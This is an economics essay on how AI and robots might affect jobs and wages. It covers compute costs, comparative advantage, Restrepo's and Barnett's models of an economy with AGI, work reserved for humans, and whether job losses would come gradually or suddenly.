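None of these tests measures whether a machine can do physical work such as unblocking a drain. About 38 per cent of American workers are in occupations where people hardly use AI, and much of that work involves moving about and handling things. Robots work best in predictable surroundings. Amazon said in 2025 that it had installed its millionth warehouse robot, yet it still employed about one and a half million people. Most of the robots carried shelves or parcels across flat floors, while people did much of the picking and packing.

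Driving is the clearest public example of a machine taking over a whole physical task. Waymo has sold taxi rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Uber now warns that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). But a driverless taxi cannot carry a passenger's suitcase upstairs, and people still have to clean and repair it.

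General-purpose robots have a shorter record. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours of work at a BMW factory, or about 72 an hour, and had placed over 99 per cent of them correctly. At 99 per cent, a robot would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift, which is a problem if each mistake stops the production line. The robots were also repeating a single task in a fixed place, so the result is weak evidence that they could do a plumber's work, where every house has different pipes.

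A robot's price may matter less than how many hours it works. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a small humanoid for $16,000 in 2024, though it could lift only a few kilograms. Suppose a stronger one costs $50,000 and lasts three years. Before power and repairs, it costs $13.33 an hour if it works 1,250 hours a year, but $2.78 if it works 6,000. A technician paid $40 an hour adds $10 to each robot's hourly cost if she can look after four robots, and $1 if she can look after forty. So a robot that seldom breaks down or needs help could undercut most wages in rich countries, even at a fairly high purchase price.

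Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can delete bad code and run the agent again, but if a robot cracks a pipe, somebody has to repair the water damage. Errors therefore cost much more on average, which makes learning by trial and error more expensive. Robots also spread more slowly than software, because somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each one, while a software update can reach every computer in a day. For these reasons, physical work will probably take longer to automate than office work, though none of them is a permanent barrier.

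### Which obstacles could be permanent

The measurements so far show no sign of a "silicon ceiling". METR's horizons are still growing exponentially, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found continuous improvement across most of them with few abrupt jumps. The human brain is a physical object that does all these tasks on about 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids a machine that can do them too, but engineers may not be able to build one at a competitive price. A ceiling for a few tasks is also much more plausible than a ceiling for everything, and would be enough to postpone the economic singularity.

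The weakness employers run into most often is missing context. A capable model may not have the information that one customer always pays late, or that a manager dislikes pie charts. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that AI needs both ability and background information to be useful, and that large firms often keep the information in separate systems that the model cannot reach. He added that there was no occupation in which people used Anthropic's Claude to automate every task (Zhao, 2026, *Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the AI future*). This seems to be only a delay for tasks where the savings would cover the cost of connecting systems and writing things down. If documenting a process costs $20,000 and automation then saves $10 each time, the firm needs to repeat the process 2,000 times to break even. Rare tasks could therefore stay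 with people for a long time, at least until AI can gather the context itself.

Some context is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully explain, such as how a nurse senses that a patient is about to get worse. This was a severe obstacle when programmers had to write out every rule, but current AI learns from examples, and language models have picked up grammar rules that few native speakers could state. AI still needs enough examples and some way to tell good results from bad ones. Nobody has recorded what nurses look at and do over millions of hours of work, and it may take years to learn whether a decision such as which research to fund was a good one. Tacit knowledge probably also only delays automation, but the delay is long in jobs where feedback is slow or rare.

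Liability adds to the cost of errors. A hospital can discipline a surgeon, and a court can order her to pay damages, but neither can do this to a machine, so the hospital or the manufacturer has to accept the risk. Insurers will charge a lot to cover that risk while they have little data on failures. If machines then prove safer than people, a hospital might instead have to explain why it let a human operate. Liability therefore delays automation without preventing it, unless lawmakers decide that a person must always be responsible.

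Energy and chips limit how many machines can work at once, however capable they are. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. Suppose that a machine drawing one kilowatt could do a person's job and, by running day and night, cover the hours of four people. Replacing everybody would take 900 million machines and 900 gigawatts, about a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. The actual figure would depend on how efficient the chips and robots were. Building that much capacity could take decades. Until then, firms would use their machines for the most profitable work, which could leave other jobs to people even if a machine could do them better.

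## Why cheaper machines need not end human jobs, and what the jobs would pay

Economists use comparative advantage, an idea from the theory of international trade, to explain how a shortage of machines could leave work for people. Whoever gives up least by doing a task has the comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better. The opportunity cost of doing the task is what they give up, measured as the value of the best other use of the same time.

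### Hiring the worse worker

Suppose a design firm has one AI system that runs eight hours a day. In an hour, it can produce 20 drawings or answer 10 client letters. A person can produce one drawing or answer two letters in that time, so the machine is faster at both. The firm has to answer 40 letters a day and can sell every drawing it makes.

| | Machine alone | Machine and person |
|---|---|---|
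| Letters the person answers | 0 | 16 |
| Letters the machine answers | 40 (4 hours) | 24 (2.4 hours) |
| Drawings the machine makes | 80 | 112 |

Hiring the person adds 32 drawings a day, or four for each hour she works, though she could draw only one an hour herself. Answering a letter takes the machine as long as making two drawings, but takes her only as long as making half of one, so she has the comparative advantage in letters.

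Hiring her adds output because the machine's time is limited. If the firm had a second machine standing idle, hiring her would add nothing. Comparative advantage only determines which task she should do. If the machine were exactly ten times as good as her at both tasks, neither would have a comparative advantage, but she would still add output by freeing some of the machine's time.

The economics writer Noah Smith made this the centre of an optimistic case about AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because his time is worth more when spent on deals. AI's equivalent of the venture capitalist's time is compute, the computing capacity it runs on. In another example, a given amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical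 engineering worth $2,000. It goes to engineering, so the human doctor keeps her patients even though her appointments are worth only $200.

Compute is scarce now, at least for the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using frontier models. If each agent covered the hours of four people, together they would cover the hours of 130 to 680 million of the world's 3.6 billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so the shortage may not protect people whose work a cheaper model can do.

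### The most an employer would pay

Suppose an AI system needs *q* hours on a chip to do what a person does in one hour, and the chip rents for *r* dollars an hour. The machine then costs *q* times *r* for that hour's work, which caps the wage just as the cost of a robot did in the bakeries:

wage ≤ *q* × *r*

In the design firm, the person answers two letters in an hour, and the machine could answer them in 0.2 hours. An hour of the machine's time is worth 20 drawings, so 0.2 hours is worth four. Her wage therefore can't exceed four drawings an hour, which is also what she adds.

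If *q* is 2, a chip rent of $3 caps the wage at $6, while a rent of $40 caps it at $80. The AI is equally good in both cases, but in the second the chip could earn much more doing something else. So wages can be high even when AI is very capable, if chips are scarce enough.

Actual rents are closer to the lower figure. Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents can also rise as AI improves. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent increase for the H100 after demand for AI jumped.

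Meanwhile, AI systems need less and less chip time for a given piece of work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This cost corresponds to *q* times *r*, so at that pace a $6 limit would fall to 46 cents in a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that list prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half each year. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models process so much more text on each task. Roodman's measure is more relevant here, because an employer replacing a worker needs a fixed standard of work and can choose the cheapest system that meets it. But his tests are math and science questions and games such as chess, and jobs may not get cheaper to automate at the same rate.

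The limit applies only to work that AI can do, because *q* is infinite for work it can't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of compute where computers can measure the result, and rise with the economy's productivity where they can't. But a breakthrough in measuring the latter kind of work would bring its pay down to the cost of compute too.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

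The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has extended this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that either people or compute can do any kind of work:

amount of work done = hours of human labour + compute used ÷ *q*

He writes *q* as α and lets it differ between kinds of work. Total output depends on the amount of each kind of work, and doubling all of these amounts doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

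The model assumes that AGI arrives and that compute, which here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work, grows without limit. AGI's arrival means that *q* becomes finite for all work and eventually settles at some positive value. Restrepo treats work that seems to need a human touch as work with a very high *q*. He doubts that parents would refuse a far better AI diagnosis for a sick child just because it lacked a human touch.

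He then divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, must grow without limit for output to do the same, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that this kind includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

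In the long run, machines do every kind of essential work, even the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage. Suppose people produced all the energy and AI did everything else. As compute grew, AI's output would multiply while the energy supply stayed the same, until energy was so valuable that moving some compute into energy production became profitable. People could still work in energy, but alongside machines. Similarly, when a large country trades with a much smaller one, the large country makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

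Once machines do all the essential work, compute and people add to output separately. Leaving out supplementary work for now:

output = *A* × (compute + compute needed to replace all the workers)

*A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, extra chips were of little use without people to work with them, but after AGI, each extra unit of compute adds as much output as the last. Suppose there are 100 workers, each equivalent to two units of compute, and a unit produces $3 of output an hour.

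| Units of compute | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $900 | $6 | 67% |
| 10,000 | $30,600 | $6 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | $3,000,600 | $6 | 0.02% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero even though nobody's pay falls, because all the growth goes to the owners of compute. How far the share falls depends on how much compute there is compared with people. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10²¹ operations a second, and others that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers matched at most 100,000 brains. If AGI needed as much computing as a brain, people would still have earned nearly all income at that point. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

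A worker in this economy earns the value of the compute needed to replace her at her most compute-intensive task. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less. For example, a fifth of the compute could provide an appointment as good as one with Smith's doctor. That compute is worth $400 in engineering and the appointment is worth only $200, so automating her job isn't worthwhile and she keeps it. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as Restrepo's prediction for most work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

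Pay could rise in a second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific research and so makes each unit of compute more productive over time. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, technology might improve by 5 per cent a year and output grow by 15 per cent. Restrepo says little about wages in this version, but his equation implies that production workers' pay would also grow by 5 per cent a year, because the compute they save would be worth more each year, though their share of income would still tend to zero.

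### Why average pay might be higher than before AGI

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. He imagines a few workers, say one in a hundred, moving to a zone without AI and producing there exactly as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would make a hundredth of the old output and so earn the old average wage. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so moving them cannot raise the total. The work they left must therefore be worth at least as much as what they make in the zone. If workers earn what they add to output, average pay is then no lower than before, though some people may be paid less.

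The proof fails if people need other scarce things, such as land, to do their work. Suppose a farmer used to grow ten loaves' worth of wheat a day on free land. If AI companies bid the rent up to eight loaves a day to build a data centre there, she can still grow ten but keeps only two. Restrepo accepts this exception, but replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Higher rents would help a farmer who owned her field, but not one who rented it.

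The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were unconvinced when they discussed the paper on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin calls the idea that people could simply break away "ridiculous", and Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the forest before anyone got there to cut wood. Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because investing in AI would pay better. Even so, he sees about a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. But his estimate depends on there being some essential task that only people can do, which Restrepo's model rules out.

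In *Discussion*, Restrepo's official discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), point out a more basic problem with the comparison. It starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy already has a good deal of it. Suppose average pay would be $20 an hour without computers, is $35 today and would be $25 after AGI. Restrepo's result would hold, but workers would earn $10 an hour less than they do today. The discussants also cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

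Thompson and his colleagues also doubt constant returns to scale. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however much compute there was, unless AI found substitutes. And as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on things like healthcare, education and entertainment, rather than buying proportionally more of everything. Thompson and his colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than the value they add, which would undermine the wage result even if production worked as Restrepo assumes. Restrepo's conclusion about growth holds up better. Thompson and his colleagues show that output could grow without limit even if machines could not do every task, provided they could do enough of them.

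### How pay would change on the way

How the transition goes depends on whether chips or software are the obstacle. Take a surveyor who earns $60 an hour, and suppose AI becomes able to do all her work with a *q* of 2. If chips rent for $40, the limit on her wage is $80, so nobody replaces her. As companies build more chips, the rent falls, and at $30 the limit is $60. After that, her pay falls gradually with the rent. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition.

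In an algorithm-binding transition, chips are already plentiful when the software arrives. If they rent for $3, the surveyor's pay falls from $60 to $6 as soon as AI can do her last task. Her earlier pay was high because employers needed the work and only people like her could do it.

Most workers do several tasks, and when compute limits automation, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute. Workers' pay dips while they move to their remaining tasks and can then recover, and total wages rise throughout. When software limits automation, total wages can jump or drop suddenly. People whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a great deal for a time, while others' pay collapses. In a related model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages also fall abruptly when machines take over the last task.

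Chips cost $3 to $11 an hour, so the algorithm-binding case looks closer to the present for work done on a computer. If AI can do an hour of a lawyer's work in an hour or two on one chip, the cost of compute doesn't keep her pay up. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two cases, because some tasks need far more computing than others.

They also question whether compute will keep growing as fast as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They cite an estimate that people would remain worth employing for decades in tasks computers could already do by analysing images, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Roodman's 13-fold annual fall is much faster than that, but it is a poor guide to the cost of installing cameras in a bakery. If compute stopped growing, the labour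 share would stop falling. In the example with 100 workers, the labour share would settle at a third if compute stopped at 400 units.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Smith thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. He argues that compute would always have an opportunity cost, however much of it there was, because a richer society would always find more for AI to do. He expects this cost to rise without limit, and people's pay to rise with it in a very rich society.

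A positive opportunity cost is plausible as long as people want more than they have, but it does not have to keep rising. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and then levels off. Even if chip time becomes more valuable, the wage limit falls if the chip time needed to replace a person shrinks faster than its value rises.

Matthew Barnett reached a much bleaker conclusion in an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for output:

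output = technology × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*

The three exponents are positive and add up to 1. If AGI can replace people at everything, each AGI system counts as extra labour. More labour lowers the value of the last hour worked unless the other factors on the right side of the equation grow too.

Barnett gives no realistic values, but a hypothetical example shows how the formula behaves. In this example, the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the wage starts at $30 an hour, and AGI multiplies labour a thousandfold.

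| What else changes | Wage per hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.90 |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold | $15 |
| Capital grows a thousandfold and technology doubles | $30 |

The first row shows Barnett's worry about the near future, that companies might add AI systems much faster than anyone could build factories and railways for them to work with. The other rows are more reassuring, because AGI could also help build the factories and improve the technology. Barnett accepts that this might keep wages high for many years.

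In the longer run he expects technological progress to slow while land and energy stay scarce. He points out that productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress must end eventually, but we can't infer from it whether that will happen in this century or long after.

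Land could matter well before then. In the last two rows of the table, land rents rise so much that an hour's wage pays for only a thousandth as much land as before. A worker might earn $30 an hour, enough for plenty of software and furniture, and still struggle to afford anything that takes a lot of land to produce. Food need not become a thousand times harder to afford, since land is only part of its cost and AI might find ways to grow more food on less land. But a wage could buy as many ordinary goods as before and still be too low to live on.

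Without AGI, subsistence eventually puts a floor under pay, because workers who cannot afford to eat die and labour becomes scarcer. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. Machines would keep doing the work, and the lowest possible wage would depend on their running costs, which might be less than the cost of a person's food. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These figures are his own guesses and don't follow from the formula. They also cover only wages, and in *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to live much better on other income.

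Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith warned in 2024 that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He compared this with farming businesses that take so much of the Colorado River's water that nearby households sometimes run short. His optimism depends on a limit that affects AI but not people. The supply of chips might be such a limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy makes chips scarce. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs depend on such a limit and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

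So a shortage of chips helps workers, but they can lose out if AI competes with people for scarce resources such as land and energy. Chips seem to be the tighter constraint at present, which favours Smith's argument. If companies learn to make chips so cheaply that land and energy become the main limits, Barnett's argument gets much stronger.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The limit on a person's wage is lower once it includes the other costs of employing her. Suppose that for each hour she works, an AI system has to spend *m* hours of chip time instructing her and checking her work, and that overheads and mistakes cost another *h* dollars. The limit is then:

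wage ≤ (*q* − *m*) × *r* − *h*

A competitive market will offer her a positive wage only if the right-hand side is above zero. This means chip time must have another valuable use, she must save more of it than managing her takes up, and the saving must be worth more than the other costs of hiring her. Textbook examples of comparative advantage usually ignore *m* and *h*, so everyone in them can find work.

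If AI got much faster than people, managing a person could use more chip time than her work saved. Suppose an hour of her work saves 12 minutes of chip time, but explaining the job to her and checking the result takes 15. Nobody would employ her even for free, and more expensive chips would only make hiring her a bigger loss. Fradkin similarly doubts that a person could contribute anything on balance in an automated chip factory.

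A positive wage may also be very small. If the right-hand side comes to 10 cents, an employer might offer her 10 cents. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that "no iron law of economics" ensures that everyone who wants a job can find one, or that jobs pay above any particular level. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a numerical example in which specialists' pay falls from 2.9 with the least capable form of AGI to 0.27 with superintelligence. Coordinators' pay falls from 1.3 to 0.25, which is no more than they could get outside the market.

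Suppose *q* is 2, and each hour a person works requires half an hour of chip time for management and $1 in other costs. With chips at $40 an hour, an employer could pay her up to $59 an hour, which is a good wage in most places. With chips at $3, the employer could pay at most $3.50. If her food and housing cost the equivalent of $8 for each hour she works, she could not live on that. A minimum wage of $10 would rule out the job, and she would be unemployed even though she still had a comparative advantage in the work.

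## Jobs kept for people by preference or by law

Comparative advantage protects workers only while machines are in short supply. Two kinds of work could survive even if chips and robots were almost free. The first is work where the human is part of what the customer buys, as in live music, sport, worship and some kinds of care. The second is work that the law reserves for people, such as judging criminal trials, holding elected office or practising a licensed profession like medicine.

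Neither kind includes work that people do only because they are still better at it than machines. The difference would show if a machine could do the job equally well for less money. Few homeowners would then pay extra for a human plumber, but many parents would still want a human nanny. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy where the human adds value in this way the "relational sector". In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested finding its limits by asking customers what they would pay if machines did everything, and what they would pay if a person did one particular task. If patients would pay more for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis, the doctor's job is relational even if machines do all the other tasks.

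In *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind distinguishes between wanting a human to do a job and believing that a human ought to do it. People may want a human because they find human work beautiful, admire human achievement or want somebody to feel what they are going through. The belief that a human ought to do a job, such as passing a prison sentence, is a moral one, and it often leads to a rule requiring a human. But such a rule may protect less work than it seems to. If a radiologist has to sign every report but software can write them, one radiologist might sign as many reports as ten used to write.

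### What people will pay for

People often claim to value human work more than their spending suggests. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. Bowdoin's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes an experiment by Abel and Johnson with real payments. Readers who knew a story was AI-generated found it less authentic, yet they gave up as much of their study pay to finish it as other readers did. Forty per cent of participants had said they would pay less for AI writing.

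Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no preference for human work in a market for simple computer games. People and an AI system each designed games by giving instructions to the same AI coding agent. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Games by professional creatives also did worse than the AI's. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. However, an AI wrote the code for every game and the players never met the designers, so the result is weak evidence of what people would pay for a live singer or a bedside nurse.

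Imas has found a preference for human work in art. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for prints, varying how many copies existed and whether AI had helped to make them. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. Imas thinks buyers assume that AI could always make another. This preference may help a painter who sells single works, but most things people buy are not exclusive, and they could not all become so.

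Evidence about human contact is weaker, because it comes mostly from opinions and business decisions. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley in which 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations. They supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent if AI were better and cheaper than people. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists were among the few they opposed replacing however good the machines became. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Imas regards this as evidence for the relational sector, but the company's chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats.

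Human chess survived the arrival of much stronger machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, yet by 2022 the game was more popular than it had been for fifty years. But many people who once dealt with friendly cashiers, accountants and financial advisers now use automated checkouts, tax software and online investment services. Susskind argues that chess fans wanted to watch people play, whereas these customers mainly wanted to pay for their shopping or file their taxes, and dealing with a person was just how they used to do it.

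### How reserved work could keep wages rising

Anton Korinek and Juelfs (2023) called work that society keeps for people after machines can do it "nostalgic jobs". In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and show that enough of these jobs would keep human labour scarce and therefore well paid.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 900 more. Output requires many different tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so the economy can't easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If nothing is reserved for people, each worker or machine adds one unit of output. Applying Korinek and Suh's formula gives these results:

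| Tasks reserved for people | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 900 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 30% | 692 | 4.31 | 62% |
| 50% | 360 | 3.24 | 90% |

Reserving up to a tenth of tasks for people changes nothing, because people already make up a tenth of the combined workforce and can do those tasks without falling behind. Beyond that, human work becomes a bottleneck and wages rise. Reserving 30 per cent of tasks more than quadruples the wage but reduces output by almost a third. Reserving half limits production so much that wages are lower than at 30 per cent. As machines multiply, a smaller reservation is enough to raise wages. If machines could do the work of 99,900 people, reserving anything over 0.1 per cent of tasks would make the 100 workers scarce.

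Korinek and Suh also simulated a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in a world where full automation becomes feasible within 20 years. The government leaves automation alone until about year 14, then slows it without stopping it. Wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches 100 per cent of what the economy could have produced. People would not be getting poorer, though. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is over four times as rich after 50 years, but its output is less than 4 per cent of that of an economy that started at the same size and grew by 10 per cent a year.

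The result depends on the reserved tasks being hard to do without. This is plausible for judges, since businesses need courts to enforce contracts, but less so for priests. If human priests became extremely expensive, many couples might have a robot conduct a secular wedding instead. Demand for priests could then fall even though the law still reserved their job for humans.

### How much people would need to spend

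For human-only services to employ most of today's workers, they would need a very large share of spending. Wages take about 60 per cent of national income. If workers' average pay stays the same relative to national income per head, the spending needed is:

share of spending = share of workers employed × 60% ÷ share of the services' revenue paid in wages

The last term matters because a theatre also pays for its building and lights. In American arts, entertainment and recreation, wages are at most about 55 per cent of value added. In one-to-one services such as tutoring, the share might be 80 per cent.

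| Share of today's workers employed | Spending needed if wages take 55% of revenue | Spending needed if wages take 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% | 38% |
| 80% | 87% | 60% |

Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or roughly three in ten workers. But that figure includes billing clerks and dishwashers, whom few customers would pay extra to keep. If the economy grew tenfold while real wages stayed the same, employing 80 per cent of workers would take only 6 to 9 per cent of spending. Many people could then have jobs that paid as well as today's but still fall far behind the owners of machines.

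Spending can shift a long way between sectors. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent today. Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $20 on human services, and the price of the goods halves. The household could buy a quarter more goods for $50 and spend the other $50 on services. Cheaper goods make services relatively expensive, but they also make the household richer, and richer people tend to want more services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices.

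The economist Philip Trammell shows how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − *e*^−machine goods) + (1 − *e*^−human services)

In a numerical example, machine goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. If each person has one unit of each, human services take 9 per cent of spending. If machine goods increase to five units per person while human services stay at one, the share of spending on human services rises to 52 per cent. With ten units of machine goods it reaches 99 per cent, because another machine good is then worth almost nothing to people.

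Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because the formula leaves out new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones to spend their money on. AI could invent new goods even faster. Trammell adds that land and natural beaches will stay scarce, so people could spend their money on those instead of on human services.

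Customers' time also limits how many people can work in one-to-one services. If 45 in every 100 people worked 35 hours a week in these services, the average person would have to spend nearly 16 hours a week receiving them. That might suit a small child or a frail widower, but other people would have to give up time they could spend on better machine-made entertainment. Tailors and cooks are an exception, because their customers don't have to be present while they work.

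Imas replies that he claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that labour's share will hold up. He argues that people never tire of status and exclusivity, since billionaires still buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers in the comments that the rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people today spend almost nothing on human performers, despite being hundreds of times richer than people were then. Trammell's evidence makes it unwise to predict future spending from what billionaires buy today, but it is weaker for nursing and teaching, which have grown into large employers, than for performers.

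### Whether such jobs could last

Machines might learn to imitate the human qualities that buyers value. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell human art from AI art. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. People judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The pattern was similar when the favourite was AI-generated, so attractive AI pictures may pass as human work. A live football match is harder to fake than a picture. Reliable labels would also help, and Imas expects certifying who made things to become a job in itself. But labels help only if buyers care about them, and buyers of computer games did not.

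Even a lasting preference for human workers might support few jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which total human work shrinks while the remaining jobs stay valuable. A famous singer can reach millions through recordings, so her high earnings don't mean there are many jobs for singers. Imas replies that his relational sector consists mostly of teachers, nurses, carers and others who cannot serve a million customers at once. Their numbers could still fall. If a doctor spends a quarter of her time with patients and machines take over the rest of her work, she can see four times as many patients. Doctors would then all stay employed only if patients bought four times as much time with them.

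Customers also need an income to hire anybody. A laid-off accountant can't support a yoga teacher, but the owners of machines can, and she can then spend her wages on other people's services. Patel objects that less money is left for human wages whenever people buy machine-made goods, because machines don't spend money on human services. Suppose owners receive $100, everybody spends 30 per cent of their income on human services, and all of that goes to wages. The first $30 in wages leads to another $9, then $2.70 and so on, for a total of about $43. That is 30 per cent of the owners' and workers' combined income of $143. Spending on machine-made goods therefore limits paid human work but doesn't eliminate it. Wages would be lower if owners preferred investing to consuming, which Trammell thinks likely once the rich compete mainly over the size of their fortunes.

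Reserving jobs for people also makes customers pay for the protection. If the law requires a $500 human signature on a contract that a machine could check for $10, the customer in effect pays the signatory a $490 tax. Lydia Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, objects to giving up growth so that "incumbents can collect rents". She adds that high human wages are a reason to automate, so the pressure to repeal such rules would grow as they raised pay. One reply is that the customer may get something for the money, such as a person who is answerable for mistakes, though this is harder to defend if the machine makes far fewer of them. Korinek and Suh suggest that even human judges might become untenable if AI were demonstrably fairer. Susskind thinks the moral case for human judges survives only for people who would want one however much worse the verdicts were.

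Foreign competition would weaken some laws reserving jobs for humans more than others. A firm could send its accounts to a country that lets machines do the work, and a patient could fly abroad for a robot surgeon. Governments could refuse to recognise foreign audits or qualifications, but that would raise costs for their own exporters and would not stop patients travelling. Jobs in courts and parliaments are much safer, because a foreign machine's ruling has no force unless local law accepts it, but they make up only a tiny fraction of employment.

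## Whether paid work would shrink gradually or collapse suddenly

People usually imagine technological unemployment growing slowly. Machines replace translators, then drivers, then bookkeepers, and each time some of the people who lose their jobs never find another. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind (2026) described a version of this in which technology makes a "gradual, but relentless" advance. At first the unemployment is frictional, meaning there are enough jobs, but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or can't see themselves doing that kind of work. It might later become structural, meaning there is not enough work for people to do.

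Chace (2025) instead expects a sudden collapse, which he calls an "avalanche". He thinks unemployment would stay low as long as there was paid work that only humans could do, although people would have to change jobs more and more often. Once machines learned to do the last of that work, the economy would go "from full employment to full unemployment much faster than we imagine". He thinks 2040 is a reasonable guess for when this would happen. If he is right, we can infer very little from low unemployment about how far away the economic singularity is.

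Chace has also written a story about such a collapse, set in 2033. By then most people earn their living by supervising AI agents, and their job descriptions have changed four times in the past year. Several AI companies then release agents with the common sense of an adult, within days of each other. Aggressive firms adopt them and dismiss everyone except a handful of people who set strategy, and their competitors have to do the same or go bankrupt. Within months, machines have taken most of the jobs in most companies in the developed world. Some countries ban the agents, but almost all give in within a year because their economies can't compete.

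The story is most believable for office work, because software cannot mend a roof and factories could not build enough robots to replace the world's roofers in a few months. The surviving strategists are also a problem for Chace's argument. If they do something machines can't, that work should have provided jobs for nearly everyone else.

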